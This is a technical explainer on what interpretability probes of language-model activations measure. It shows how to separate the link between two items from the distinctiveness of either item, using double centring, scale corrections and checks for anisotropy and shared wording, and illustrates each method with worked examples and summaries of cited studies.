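# What interpretability probes measure: relatedness, distinctiveness and how to tell them apart

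## Activations, probes and the two readings of a signal

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how their internal workings produce their behaviour. Much of the work on language models relies on probes. A probe takes the numbers that a model computes while it processes a text and turns them into a score or a label, such as "noun", "negative review" or "these two words are synonyms". *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method back to 2015 studies of word vectors. Researchers have since used probes to look for grammar, sentiment and factual knowledge inside models. Many of the resulting claims are about links that a model makes between two words, or between a name and a concept.

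A claim of that kind is based on a signal, which is a number such as a cosine, a projection or an accuracy. The signal can be high because the model represents the two items as related. It can also be high because one item stands out from everything else in the comparison, in which case pairing that item with almost anything would have given a high number. The signal alone is not enough to tell which reading is correct.

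### What the model computes

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from one token's position to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the list it receives. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as

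$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for a token at a given layer. In the residual stream it has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a word has no single activation. By the middle layers, the vector for "cup" in "a cup of coffee" includes information that attention has copied from the earlier words, so it differs from the vector for "cup" in a report on a football final. The individual entries of the residual stream also have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's matrices to match, and leave its behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore work with directions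 and angles. When they need one vector for a whole text, they usually average the activations of its tokens or use the last token's activation.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the probe its name and compared it to a thermometer inserted at many points in a network. At each layer of an image classifier, they fitted a linear classifier, $\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$, to predict the image's label from the activation $h$. They trained only $W$ and $b$, so the measurement did not alter the network. Belinkov generalises this to any classifier that maps a model's representations to a property of interest, and stresses that its performance depends on the classifier and its labelled dataset as well as on the model. Here, "probe" also covers fixed formulas that need no training, such as the distance between two word representations.

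### Three kinds of signal

The simplest signal is the similarity of two activations, usually their cosine:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) uses it to look for concepts in reasoning that a model has written in an encoded form. To look for the astronaut Sally Ride, the study takes the activation at the last token of a short text that ends in her name and subtracts activations for random baseline words, which removes some of what any word would have contributed. It then computes the cosine between the resulting reference vector and the model's activations along the encoded text.

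Projection onto a concept vector is the usual signal when the claim links an item with a concept. The researcher collects activations from texts with the concept and from texts without it, and subtracts one mean from the other:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no concept})$$

The score of a new activation $h$ is $v \cdot h$, its projection onto the direction $v$. In Barez and colleagues' example of refusal, the two groups are prompts that a model refuses and matched prompts with which it should comply. The projection then measures how far the activation lies along the refusal direction. Reading the projection as the strength of a concept assumes that the model encodes the concept as a direction. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

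A third approach is to train a probe on labelled pairs. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, drew 1,000 pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a lexical database: synonyms (happy, joyful), antonyms (happy, sad), hypernyms (dog, animal) and hyponyms (dog, beagle). They added 1,000 random pairs, such as dog and table, and put every pair into three neutral sentences like "Consider A and B together". They then averaged the activations over the tokens and trained a logistic regression to predict which of the five classes a pair belonged to. On Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, the probe at the best layer for each class correctly classified 98 per cent of antonym pairs, 93 per cent of random pairs, 84 per cent of hyponyms, 75 per cent of hypernyms and 74 per cent of synonyms.

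### Relatedness and distinctiveness

Relatedness is the part of a pair's score that remains after subtracting the separate contributions of the two items. We can estimate those contributions from scores for many pairs. Distinctiveness is how far a representation stands out from the others in the comparison set, whatever it is paired with. It covers at least three situations, which call for different checks. An item can lie far from the average of all items, two classes of inputs can be easy to separate, or an item can be unexpected in its sentence.

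In this example with invented numbers, a model has no link between the words "quartz" and "pelican". Every word's activation is the sum of a common part, which points in the same direction for all words, and a word-specific part, which is perpendicular to the common part and to the word-specific parts of all unlinked words. Both parts have length 1 for an ordinary word, so two unlinked ordinary words have a cosine of $1/(\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}) = 0.50$, all of it due to the common part.

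If "quartz" lies far from the average, perhaps because the word is rare, and its common part has length 3, its cosine with "pelican" rises to $3/(\sqrt{10}\cdot\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.67$. So does its cosine with every other ordinary word to which it has no link. "Pelican" and "harbour" are two ordinary words whose own parts do overlap, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. Their total cosine is $(1+0.3)/2 = 0.65$, which is lower than that of the unlinked pair "quartz" and "pelican".

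Context can do the same to a word that is not unusual in itself. "Pelican" is ordinary in "a pelican landed on the pier" but very improbable in "she buttered a slice of pelican". If the misfit lengthens its common part to 3 as well, the cosine between "quartz" and "pelican" becomes $9/10 = 0.90$, even though their own parts are as far apart as before.

There is evidence that misfits leave traces in activations. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted Gaussian density models to the intermediate layers of three language models to estimate how typical each activation was. In RoBERTa, which performed best, anomalies of word form and syntax showed up in earlier layers than anomalies of meaning, and violations of common sense did not show up at any intermediate layer. How much unexpectedness distorts a score therefore probably depends on the layer and the kind of misfit,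 so a researcher who rules out this distortion at one layer may still find it at another.

A probe for grammaticality might likewise be measuring probability, since ungrammatical sentences are often improbable. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) compares such a probe's scores with the model's log-probabilities for the same sentences. On BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the rank correlation was only moderate, and the probe separated the two kinds of sentence better than log-probability did. The probe's score is therefore not just a rescaled probability, though it may still depend partly on probability.

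A probe can also score well because its two classes differ in something other than the relation it is meant to detect. Suppose a researcher trains a pair probe on linked pairs from a nature encyclopaedia (heron and marsh, granite and feldspar) and unlinked pairs from an office catalogue (stapler and envelope). A probe that has learned only to distinguish the two vocabularies will classify held-out pairs from these sources almost without error. It will also label "quartz" and "pelican" as linked, because both are encyclopaedia words. A concept vector computed as the difference of means between two such sets has the same weakness, because it includes every average difference between them, not only the intended concept.

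### What accuracy measures

Alain and Bengio wrote that their probes "only measure the level of linear separability" of the activations at a layer. Even an untrained network can make its inputs easier to separate, so separability need not mean that the network has learned anything about them. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a linear classifier had a test error of 8 per cent on the raw images and 2 per cent on the activations of a network with random weights.

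High accuracy on held-out data is good evidence that two sets of activations differ, but not of how they differ. Barez and colleagues mention that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe trained to recognise nouns may be detecting word frequency instead. Control tasks, which give the probe arbitrary labels to learn, can expose a probe that memorises its items, but a probe that has found a real but irrelevant difference may still pass. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

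Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, proves the point about high accuracy in a few lines. Let $T$ be the target, say whether a restaurant review praises the service, and let $N$ be a nuisance, an attribute other than the target that may move the score, say whether the review praises the food. Both take the value 0 or 1. Consider two scores:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

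With $\alpha = 0.5$, reviews that praise the service score 1 or 1.5 under $s_2$, and the others score 0 or 0.5. Every positive example therefore ranks above every negative one under both $s_1$ and $s_2$, so both have an AUROC of 1, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outranks a randomly chosen negative one. But if someone rewrites only the sentence about the food, $s_2$ changes by 0.5 and $s_1$ does not change. No accuracy test on the service labels can distinguish the two scores, however large the test set. Klein concludes that decodability, meaning how well a probe predicts held-out labels, is an unreliable guide to whether the score also varies with some named nuisance, but not that probes are invalid.

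### What "association" can mean

So far "link" has meant several things. The oldest distinction in this area is between shared meaning and co-occurrence. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) illustrates it with "car", which is similar to "bike" because both have wheels and are means of transport, but associated with "petrol" because the two occur together in the world and in language. Similarity and association overlap considerably. Across word pairs from a large study in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind, strength of association correlated at 0.65 with a WordNet measure of similarity, but more than a tenth of the pairs, including "refrigerator" and "food", had very low similarity.

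In WordSim-353, for years a standard test of word similarity, "coffee" and "cup" score 6.8 out of 10, higher than "car" and "train", and raters were told to count antonyms as similar. A cosine measure validated by its agreement with these ratings may therefore capture association well but shared meaning poorly.

A claim can also name a particular relation between words, as Diera and Scherp do. This is separate from a claim that the words are close, because closeness does not establish which relation holds, and a probe can identify a relation between words that are not especially close. For example, "happy" and "sad" appear in much the same contexts, so their vectors tend to be close and cosine similarity does not easily distinguish them from synonyms. Yet antonymy was the easiest of the four relations for the trained probe to identify, and synonymy was the hardest.

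The claim that the model uses the link requires the most evidence. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes whether activations carry information about a property from whether the model uses that information to perform its task. These are easy to confuse when interpreting a probing result. Probe accuracy is evidence for the first, but testing the second requires intervening in the model and observing what changes.

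Researchers have to say which of these claims they are making before anyone can decide what counts as a confound. Expectedness is the clearest example. "Coffee" is a likely word after "a cup of" because the words often occur together. If association means co-occurrence, subtracting expectedness from the score removes part of what the researcher wants to measure. Expectedness is also part of what models compute. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers can at best approximate how often one token follows another, and that larger models keep a similar direct path, which helps produce "Obama" after "Barack". If the claim is about shared meaning, expectedness is a confound, because it raises the score of "coffee" and "cup", which have little meaning in common. Pairs such as "camel" and "dromedary" are then more informative, because they mean nearly the same thing but "dromedary"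 is so rare that co-occurrence is a less likely explanation for a high score.

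## Separate the pair effect from the item effects

To separate a link between two items from the distinctiveness of either one, a researcher can score many pairs and write each score as a sum:

$$s(i,j) = \mu + a(i) + b(j) + r(i,j)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the scores, and $a(i)$ and $b(j)$ are the item effects, the amounts that the first and second items add to the score of every pair they appear in. The remainder, $r(i,j)$, is the pair effect. An item that stands out from the rest tends to raise or lower all its scores, which shows up in its item effect, while a link between two particular items shows up in their pair effect.

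Psychologists use the same sum when the members of a group rate one another. *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses* (Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) gives the example of people judging how nervous the others are. Each rating combines how nervous the rater finds people in general, how nervous the rated person seems to everybody, and a remainder, which is the rater's particular view of that person.

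### Subtracting row and column means

To compute the terms, put the first items in the rows of a table and the second items in the columns, and fill in every cell. With $\bar{s}_{i}$ for the mean of row $i$ and $\bar{s}_{j}$ for the mean of column $j$,

$$a(i) = \bar{s}_{i} - \mu, \qquad b(j) = \bar{s}_{j} - \mu, \qquad r(i,j) = s(i,j) - \bar{s}_{i} - \bar{s}_{j} + \mu$$

The formula adds the overall mean back because the row mean and the column mean both contain it, so subtracting them removes it twice. Statisticians call this procedure double centering, and *New Perspectives on Centering* (2021) points out that the row and column means can be subtracted in either order.

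Take four invented scores:

| | leash | xylophone | row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| spoon | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| column mean | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

On the raw scores, "dog" goes better with "xylophone" than with "leash". But "xylophone" scores high with "spoon" too. Its item effect is 0.65 − 0.58 = +0.07, while that of "leash" is −0.07. "Dog" has an item effect of +0.08 and "spoon" one of −0.08. The pair effects are then

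- dog–leash: 0.62 − 0.66 − 0.51 + 0.58 = +0.03
- dog–xylophone: 0.70 − 0.66 − 0.65 + 0.58 = −0.03
- spoon–leash: 0.40 − 0.50 − 0.51 + 0.58 = −0.03
- spoon–xylophone: 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.65 + 0.58 = +0.03

The order of the two "dog" pairs has reversed, as one would hope. But spoon–xylophone has exactly the same pair effect as dog–leash. This always happens in a two-by-two table, because the pair effects in each row and column sum to zero, so any one of them determines the other three. These four numbers could come from a link between "dog" and "leash", a link between "spoon" and "xylophone", or something that lowers the score of "dog" with "xylophone" in particular.

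Adding items to the table can settle the matter. Suppose the researcher adds "cloud" and "hammer" to the rows and "sock" and "planet" to the columns. In both new rows, "xylophone" scores 0.20 above "leash", as it does in the row for "spoon". In both new columns, "dog" scores 0.10 above "spoon", as it does in the column for "xylophone". Dog–leash is then the only cell that breaks both patterns, scoring 0.12 higher than they imply. If everything else in the table is additive, the pair effect is now about +0.07 for dog–leash and below +0.01 for spoon–xylophone.

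In general, when a single linked pair has a bonus of $\delta$ in a table with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, its pair effect is

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

In a two-by-two table, only a quarter of the bonus appears in the pair effect, compared with just over half in a four-by-four table and 81 per cent in a ten-by-ten table. The rest goes into the mean and the item effects.

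### Which pairs to include, and how often to measure them

Because the pair effects sum to zero, each is relative to the other items in the table. If "dog" appears only with "leash", "kennel", "collar" and "bone", a link to all four raises the mean of its row, and the subtraction counts that link as an item effect of "dog". If "dog" is linked equally to half the columns in a table with many other rows, about half of each link is counted as an item effect. Most of the columns should therefore be items with no expected link to the row item, ideally ones that resemble the linked items in frequency and word type.

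Pairs of an item with itself should be analyzed separately. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences about a conference that runs from one month to another. The model had to name the month that ends an equally long interval starting in a third month. They varied the three months independently and split the last token's activation into parts for each month, each pair of months and all three together. In the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, the part for the first two months had an average length of 7.4 when they were the same month and between 2.3 and 5.9 when they differed. Arora and colleagues left repeated months out of their main results because such large values could have dominated those results.

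The problem is obvious with cosines, since every item has a cosine of 1 with itself. But if the researcher leaves the diagonal empty, each row mean is an average over a different set of columns, and subtracting the means is no longer exact. Fitting $\mu$, $a$ and $b$ to the filled cells by least squares solves this.

Noise is harder to deal with. If the table has one measurement per pair, accidental features of that measurement, such as the wording of the sentence that contained the two words, end up in $r(i,j)$. Nestler and colleagues note that with a single rating variable the relationship effect "cannot be differentiated from measurement error". The remedy in *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components* is to measure each pair at least twice. For a language model, this means putting the pair into several different sentences, because repeating the same sentence produces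 the same activation every time.

Two is a bare minimum. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) splits the variation in models' numerical answers between tasks and wordings. Its rule of thumb is that the simple calculation is reasonably stable only if most cells have at least 20 to 30 responses and very few have fewer than about 5. With fewer responses, the paper recommends a model that pools information across cells.

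### When item effects multiply

The subtraction assumes that item effects add. If they multiply, it leaves pair effects where there is no link at all. Let the rows have strengths 1 and 2 and the columns 1 and 3, and let each score be the product of the two:

| | column strength 1 | column strength 3 | row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| row strength 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| row strength 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| column mean | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

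Nothing in this table belongs to a particular pair. Yet the pair effect in the bottom right cell is 6 − 4 − 4.5 + 3 = +0.5, and it is +0.5 in the top left cell and −0.5 in the other two. For strengths $x_i$ and $y_j$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, the false pair effect is always

$$r(i,j) = (x_i - \bar{x})(y_j - \bar{y})$$

It is large and positive when both items are far above average, so two distinctive items look linked even after the correction.

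Cosines can behave like this. In the earlier example of "quartz" and "pelican", the cosine of two unlinked words is the product of one number for each word, 0.71 if the word is ordinary and 0.95 if it is distinctive. Subtracting row and column means from the four possible cosines leaves a pair effect of about +0.015 for two distinctive words, even though they are unlinked. This effect is small, but a researcher who ranks the pairs in a large table by pair effect may find the top of the list full of such pairs.

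Taking logarithms first removes the problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms. The logarithms of 1, 3, 2 and 6 are 0, 1.10, 0.69 and 1.79. Going from the first column to the second adds 1.10 in both rows, so every pair effect is zero.

Logarithms need positive scores, though, and cosines and projections can be zero or negative. Biologists have a correction that avoids them. Dunn, Wahl and Gloor (2008), in *Mutual information without the influence of phylogeny or entropy*, were looking for positions in a protein family that evolve together, and each position had a background level of shared information with all the others. The correction, as *Mutual information and variants for protein domain-domain contact prediction* sets it out, subtracts the product of the two items' means divided by the overall mean:

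$$s(i,j) - \frac{\bar{s}_{i}\,\bar{s}_{j}}{\mu}$$

For the bottom right cell this is 6 − (4 × 4.5)/3 = 0, and the result is also zero for the other three cells. The formula is unreliable when the overall mean is close to zero, and it produces small false pair effects when the item effects are additive.

The researcher has to choose a scale, and the choice can change the result whenever the score is a nonlinear function of some underlying quantity. *Discourse on measurement* gives the example of two experimental conditions that have additive effects on the strength of a memory but still interact in their effects on the probability of recall, because that probability is a nonlinear function of strength. Probes that output probabilities also have a nonlinear function built in. For a logistic regression, it is usually safer to decompose the score before converting it to a probability.

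*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests whether a language model's success at recalling a fact is the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the task used to ask for it. The interaction between fact and task accounted for 21 to 23 per cent of the variance in models after post-training when probabilities were normalised for chance, and 41 per cent in the final model when they were not. The interaction appeared on both scales, but its size depended partly on the scale.

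Some pair effects remain under any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives a criterion based on plotting the scores against the columns, with one line per row. If the lines do not cross, some order-preserving transformation removes the interaction. If they cross and the order of the columns really reverses from one row to another, no such transformation can remove it. The dog–leash table has no such reversal, since "xylophone" scores higher than "leash" in both rows. Taking logarithms leaves the signs of its four pair effects unchanged, as does the product correction, but a more contrived transformation would bring them all to zero. Had dog–xylophone scored 0.55 instead of 0.70, "leash" would have scored higher than "xylophone" with "dog" and lower with "spoon", and no order-preserving transformation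 could have removed the interaction. A reversal larger than the noise is strong evidence of a pair effect, but many real links will not produce one, so its absence is only weak evidence against a link.

### The same subtraction on activations

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, apply the subtraction to activations instead of scores. Their items are words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. For each word $i$ and class $c$ they average the word's activations over the sentences in which it has that class. This gives a table of mean vectors $M[i,c]$, which they split into

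$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

Every term is now a vector. $\alpha(\text{walk})$ is what all uses of "walk" share, $\beta(\text{verb})$ is what all verbs share, and the interaction $\gamma(\text{walk}, \text{verb})$ is what remains for "walk" as a verb. With only two classes, the interaction for "walk" as a noun is the negative of this vector, so we cannot tell from the numbers which use is the unusual one, as in the two-by-two table.

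The vector version and the score version agree when the score is a projection onto a fixed direction $v$. Projecting every term of the equation onto $v$ gives a sum of four numbers, and the last, $v \cdot \gamma(i,c)$, is the pair effect of the projected scores. This simple relation doesn't hold for a cosine, which also divides by the vectors' lengths.

Houghton and colleagues measure the size of each part by its squared length, summed over the table and divided by the total for all three parts, so that the three shares add up to one. Noise would inflate these shares. A word's mean activation in a class comes from a limited number of sentences, and the interaction, as the remainder, absorbs whatever error the other terms leave. They therefore divide the sentences for each word and class into two halves and compute the interaction separately in each. If the two estimates are $\gamma + e_1$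 and $\gamma + e_2$, with independent errors that average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\gamma+e_1)\cdot(\gamma+e_2)\right] = \lVert\gamma\rVert^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\gamma+e_1\rVert^2 = \lVert\gamma\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e_1\rVert^2$$

The squared length of a single estimate includes noise that the dot product of the estimates from the two halves leaves out. Houghton and colleagues redraw the split 200 times and count a part as present if its 95 per cent interval excludes zero. The same method works for a table of scores if one multiplies each pair's effect in one half of the sentences by its effect in the other half and averages the products.

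To check the method, they constructed artificial activations with known shares and ran the analysis on them 252,000 times. With 24 observations per word and class and at least 768 dimensions, the median estimate was 0.101 for a true interaction share of 0.100, and 0.242 for a true share of 0.240. When there was no interaction, the median estimate was 0.000 and the method reported an interaction in about 5 per cent of runs, which is the expected false-positive rate. Raising the variation between contexts to fifty times the variation between words and classes barely changed the estimates.

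Smaller samples gave less precise results. Across all the widths tested, including very narrow ones, 5 per cent of the runs without an interaction produced a share above 0.031 with 24 observations and above 0.064 with 10.

### What the six models showed

Houghton and colleagues then analysed six language models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Three belong to the Pythia family, and three are OPT-BabyLM models, trained on about as much language as a child might encounter. The material was 78 word forms that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. Each form had at least ten occurrences in each class, and the median was between 15 and 19. Before the analysis they rescaled every dimension of the activations, so that a few outlier dimensions could not dominate. At the deepest layer, the shares had these ranges across the six models:

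| | Item | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.657–0.846 | 0.050–0.098 | 0.096–0.245 |
| Grammatical role | 0.828–0.904 | 0.039–0.078 | 0.045–0.094 |

The class ranges come from the paper's tables; its running text has the two swapped.

In every model, most of the structure in the table is due to the word alone. This makes inferring links from raw similarities risky, because a measure that responds to everything in the activation will respond mainly to which words are present. The interaction is clear for part of speech. The lowest shares for grammatical role are less certain given the sample sizes, although activations as wide as these gave fewer large errors than narrow ones in the constructed data.

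The shares also exclude variation from one sentence to the next. When this is included, the interaction accounts for only 2 to 8 per cent of all the variation in individual tokens, and the particular context accounts for 56 to 72 per cent.

The embedding layer provides a check on the method. The model has not yet used the surrounding words there, so "walk" has nearly the same vector in both classes and there should be almost no interaction. The measured interaction share at that layer was between 0.0009 and 0.0088, and it grew in later layers. For part of speech, the Pythia models ended with a share of 0.23 to 0.24, about twice that of the OPT-BabyLM models. The Pythia models were trained on roughly a hundred times as much text, but also on a different kind of text, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

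Houghton and colleagues also measured whether the parts point in the same directions. They projected the interaction onto the subspace spanned by the item and class vectors and measured the fraction of its squared length that remained. Some would remain in any subspace, so they repeated the projection with 200 random subspaces of the same dimension. This baseline applies only to the overlaps in direction, not to the shares. For part of speech, 11 to 24 per cent of the interaction lay in the item and class directions, while the upper end of the random baseline was 2 to 6 per cent, depending on the model.

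Because of this overlap, removing item effects from activations by projecting out all the item and class directions would also delete part of the interaction. Subtracting the item means leaves the interaction intact.

Houghton and colleagues then used a probe to test what the interaction contains. Working within one word at a time, they removed from every token the direction that separates the two classes on average, and trained a logistic regression to tell, for example, noun uses of "walk" from verb uses. It classified part of speech correctly 94 per cent of the time in the largest Pythia model and 90 per cent in the largest OPT-BabyLM model. For grammatical role, its accuracy was 84 and 80 per cent respectively. When they shuffled the class labels within each word, accuracy was between 50 and 52 per cent. They did not run the probe on the four smaller models.

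The probe could have been picking up the preceding words, since "walk" the noun tends to follow different words from "walk" the verb. To estimate how much of the interaction comes from the preceding words, Houghton and colleagues predicted each activation from the previous token's activation, using a linear map fitted on other words. At the deepest layer, this accounted for 8 to 21 per cent of the interaction, and replacing the linear map with a small neural network changed the figure by at most 3 percentage points. Most of the interaction therefore seems to depend on the word itself. However, this check concerns the average vectors and does not establish how much of the probe's accuracy would remain without the context.

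### Interactions that nobody planted

Before turning to language models, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer on artificial languages in which they controlled the strength of each effect. When the language had no interaction, networks with a nonlinear hidden layer still showed an interaction in 45 per cent of runs at the greatest width, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. Purely linear networks could not do this, because a linear function of a sum is itself a sum.

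A small calculation shows how a nonlinearity can have this effect. The networks used ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose such a unit receives the sum of two item effects, each either −1 or +1. The four possible sums are −2, 0, 0 and 2, which the unit turns into 0, 0, 0 and 2. Subtracting row and column means from these outputs leaves pair effects of plus and minus 0.5, although the input contained none. This is the problem of scale again, but the nonlinearity is now inside the network, so the researcher can't prevent it by choosing a different score.

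The tests on constructed data show that these interactions are present in the activations, but they do not reflect anything in the training data that was specific to a word and its class. A pair effect that differs reliably from zero is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a link between two items. With enough sentences, almost any pair in a nonlinear model may pass such a test. The size of the effect is more informative. In the artificial learners the median share was 0.0056, about an eighth of the smallest share in the language models. But those learners had one hidden layer and the language models have 12 or 24, so a transformer might produce a larger share in the same way. A better comparison is with the pair effects of many unlinked pairs in the same model and layer, including pairs of items with large item effects.

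### From grammatical classes to pairs of items

Houghton and colleagues study words in grammatical classes, so their results do not directly support applying their method to pairs of items such as "dog" and "leash". The same equation applies, with the second item in place of the class. But a class has thousands of examples in ordinary text, while many pairs of words hardly ever occur in the same sentence, so the researcher will probably have to write the sentences. With 24 sentences per pair, a table of 50 by 50 items needs 60,000 sentences. The tests on constructed data covered only two or four columns and would have to be repeated for a table of that shape.

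The study of months by Arora and colleagues comes closer, since its items are tokens that appear together in a sentence. It also shows that a pair effect may have little influence on the model's answer. The activations contained an interaction for each of the three pairs of months, ordered by the distance between the two months. Removing the interaction between the first two months from the middle layers sharply reduced the model's accuracy, because the task depends on the interval between them. Removing either of the other two interactions barely changed it. Control experiments suggested that such an interaction can arise simply because two months occur together in the text.

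## Check similarity scores and concept-vector readings

Separating item effects from pair effects requires a table of scores for many pairs. Many studies instead report a single cosine or projection, with a few others for comparison. That score depends on the formula used and on features of the activation space unrelated to the pair.

### Dot product, cosine and projection

To compute the dot product of two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. The cosine divides this number by both vectors' lengths, and the projection of $a$ onto $b$ divides it only by the length of $b$:

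$$a \cdot b = \sum_k a_k b_k, \qquad \text{projection of } a \text{ onto } b = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert} = \lVert a\rVert \cos(a,b)$$

Some studies leave out the division by $\lVert b\rVert$ when they project onto a concept vector, which makes the scores of different concepts hard to compare.

Take $a = (2, 1, 0)$ and $b = (-1, 3, 0)$, two vectors that have little to do with each other:

| Change | Dot product | Cosine | Projection of $a$ onto $b$ |
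|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Double $a$ | 2 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Add (5, 5, 0) to both | 76 | 0.92 | 8.50 |
| Add (5, 5, 0) to $a$ only | 11 | 0.38 | 3.48 |
| Set the third entry of both to 20 | 401 | 0.98 | 19.80 |
| Set the third entry of $a$ only to 20 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Doubling $a$ changes the dot product and the projection but not the cosine. Adding the same vector to both vectors, as a shared mean does, makes a nearly unrelated pair look almost identical. A concept vector is usually a difference of means, which cancels the shared mean, but the activation a researcher compares with it still contains that mean. In the fourth row, which shows this case, the cosine rises to 0.38, but a different mean could have lowered it.

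One very large dimension inflates the cosine when both vectors have it and hides similarity in their other dimensions when only one does. It also magnifies small errors. If the third entry of $b$ were 0.3 instead of 0, the dot product of $b$ with $(2, 1, 20)$ would be 7 instead of 1.

### Narrow cones, outlier dimensions and hubs

Language models have both problems. Their activations tend to cluster in a narrow cone around a shared direction, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated words can have high cosines. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) traces this observation to 2019 papers by Ethayarajh and by Gao and colleagues. It attributes the cone to a few outlier, or "rogue", dimensions that vary far more than the rest. It cites Kovaleva and colleagues (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) and Puccetti and colleagues (2022) on these dimensions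 and their link to word frequency.

The link to frequency means the distortion affects some word pairs more than others. If a large dimension mostly reflects how common a word is, two rare words will have similar values there, and their cosine will be high whatever they mean. Comparing pairs within the same frequency band is a simple check.

A hub is an item that is close to nearly everything. In the earlier invented example, "quartz" had a common part three times as long as an ordinary word's, which brought it closer to "pelican" and "harbour" than they were to each other, so it would be the nearest neighbour of both. You can find hubs by listing the ten nearest neighbours of every item and counting how often each item appears in the lists. The average count is ten, so an item that appears several hundred times is a hub.

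The usual remedy for a shared direction is mean-centring, which means subtracting the average activation of all the items before computing cosines. In a large vocabulary of mostly ordinary words, the average contains about one unit of the common part. Subtracting it leaves "quartz" with two units and ordinary words with none. The cosine between "quartz" and "pelican" then falls to about 0, and the cosine between "pelican" and "harbour" is about 0.3, as it should be.

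Mean-centring does not help when both items stand out. If "pelican" also has a common part of length 3, as it did in "she buttered a slice of pelican", both words keep two units after centring. Their cosine is then 4/5 = 0.80, compared with 0.90 before. The reason is clearest for dot products:

$$(x_i - \bar{x}) \cdot (x_j - \bar{x}) = x_i \cdot x_j - x_i \cdot \bar{x} - \bar{x} \cdot x_j + \bar{x} \cdot \bar{x}$$

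The two middle terms are a row mean and a column mean of the table of dot products, and the last term is the table's overall mean. So centring the activations is the same as subtracting row and column means from the scores, and it leaves the same false link between two items whose effects multiply.

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) show how much centring matters in practice. They predicted the cosine between two words' activations from several other measures of similarity, in eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the predictions explained 50 per cent of the variance in the cosines without centring and 59 per cent with it.

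### Shared wording

Overlap in wording is harder to remove because it is a property of the pair. Two sentences made of the same words may have close activations even if neither is close to anything else, so subtracting item effects doesn't remove the effect of the overlap.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, test for it with triplets. Each has an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ with the same meaning, and a distractor $x$ with similar wording and a different meaning. An example would be "The nurse thanked the doctor", "The doctor received thanks from the nurse" and "The doctor thanked the nurse". With $D$ for the distance between two activations after scaling both to length 1, which ranks pairs exactly as the cosine does, a triplet counts as a success if

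$$D(a,p) < \min\{D(a,x),\, D(p,x)\}$$

If the three distances came in random order, a third of the triplets would succeed.

Rizwan and colleagues ran the test at every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two embedding models, which are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Errors due to overlap became less common in later layers but did not disappear. Averaging the activations of all tokens generally worked better than using the last token. The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor mostly swaps one named entity for another. On SugarCrepe++, which makes subtler changes, they did well when the main object changed but much worse when only an attribute (such as colour) or a relation (such as who did what to whom) changed.

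They also trained a probe to recover each token's identity from its activation. It did worst in the middle layers, which also had the most overlap errors. A probe's failure to recover the words therefore doesn't rule out overlap as a confound. A better check is to include distractors that share most of their wording with the anchor.

### Do similar activations go with similar associations?

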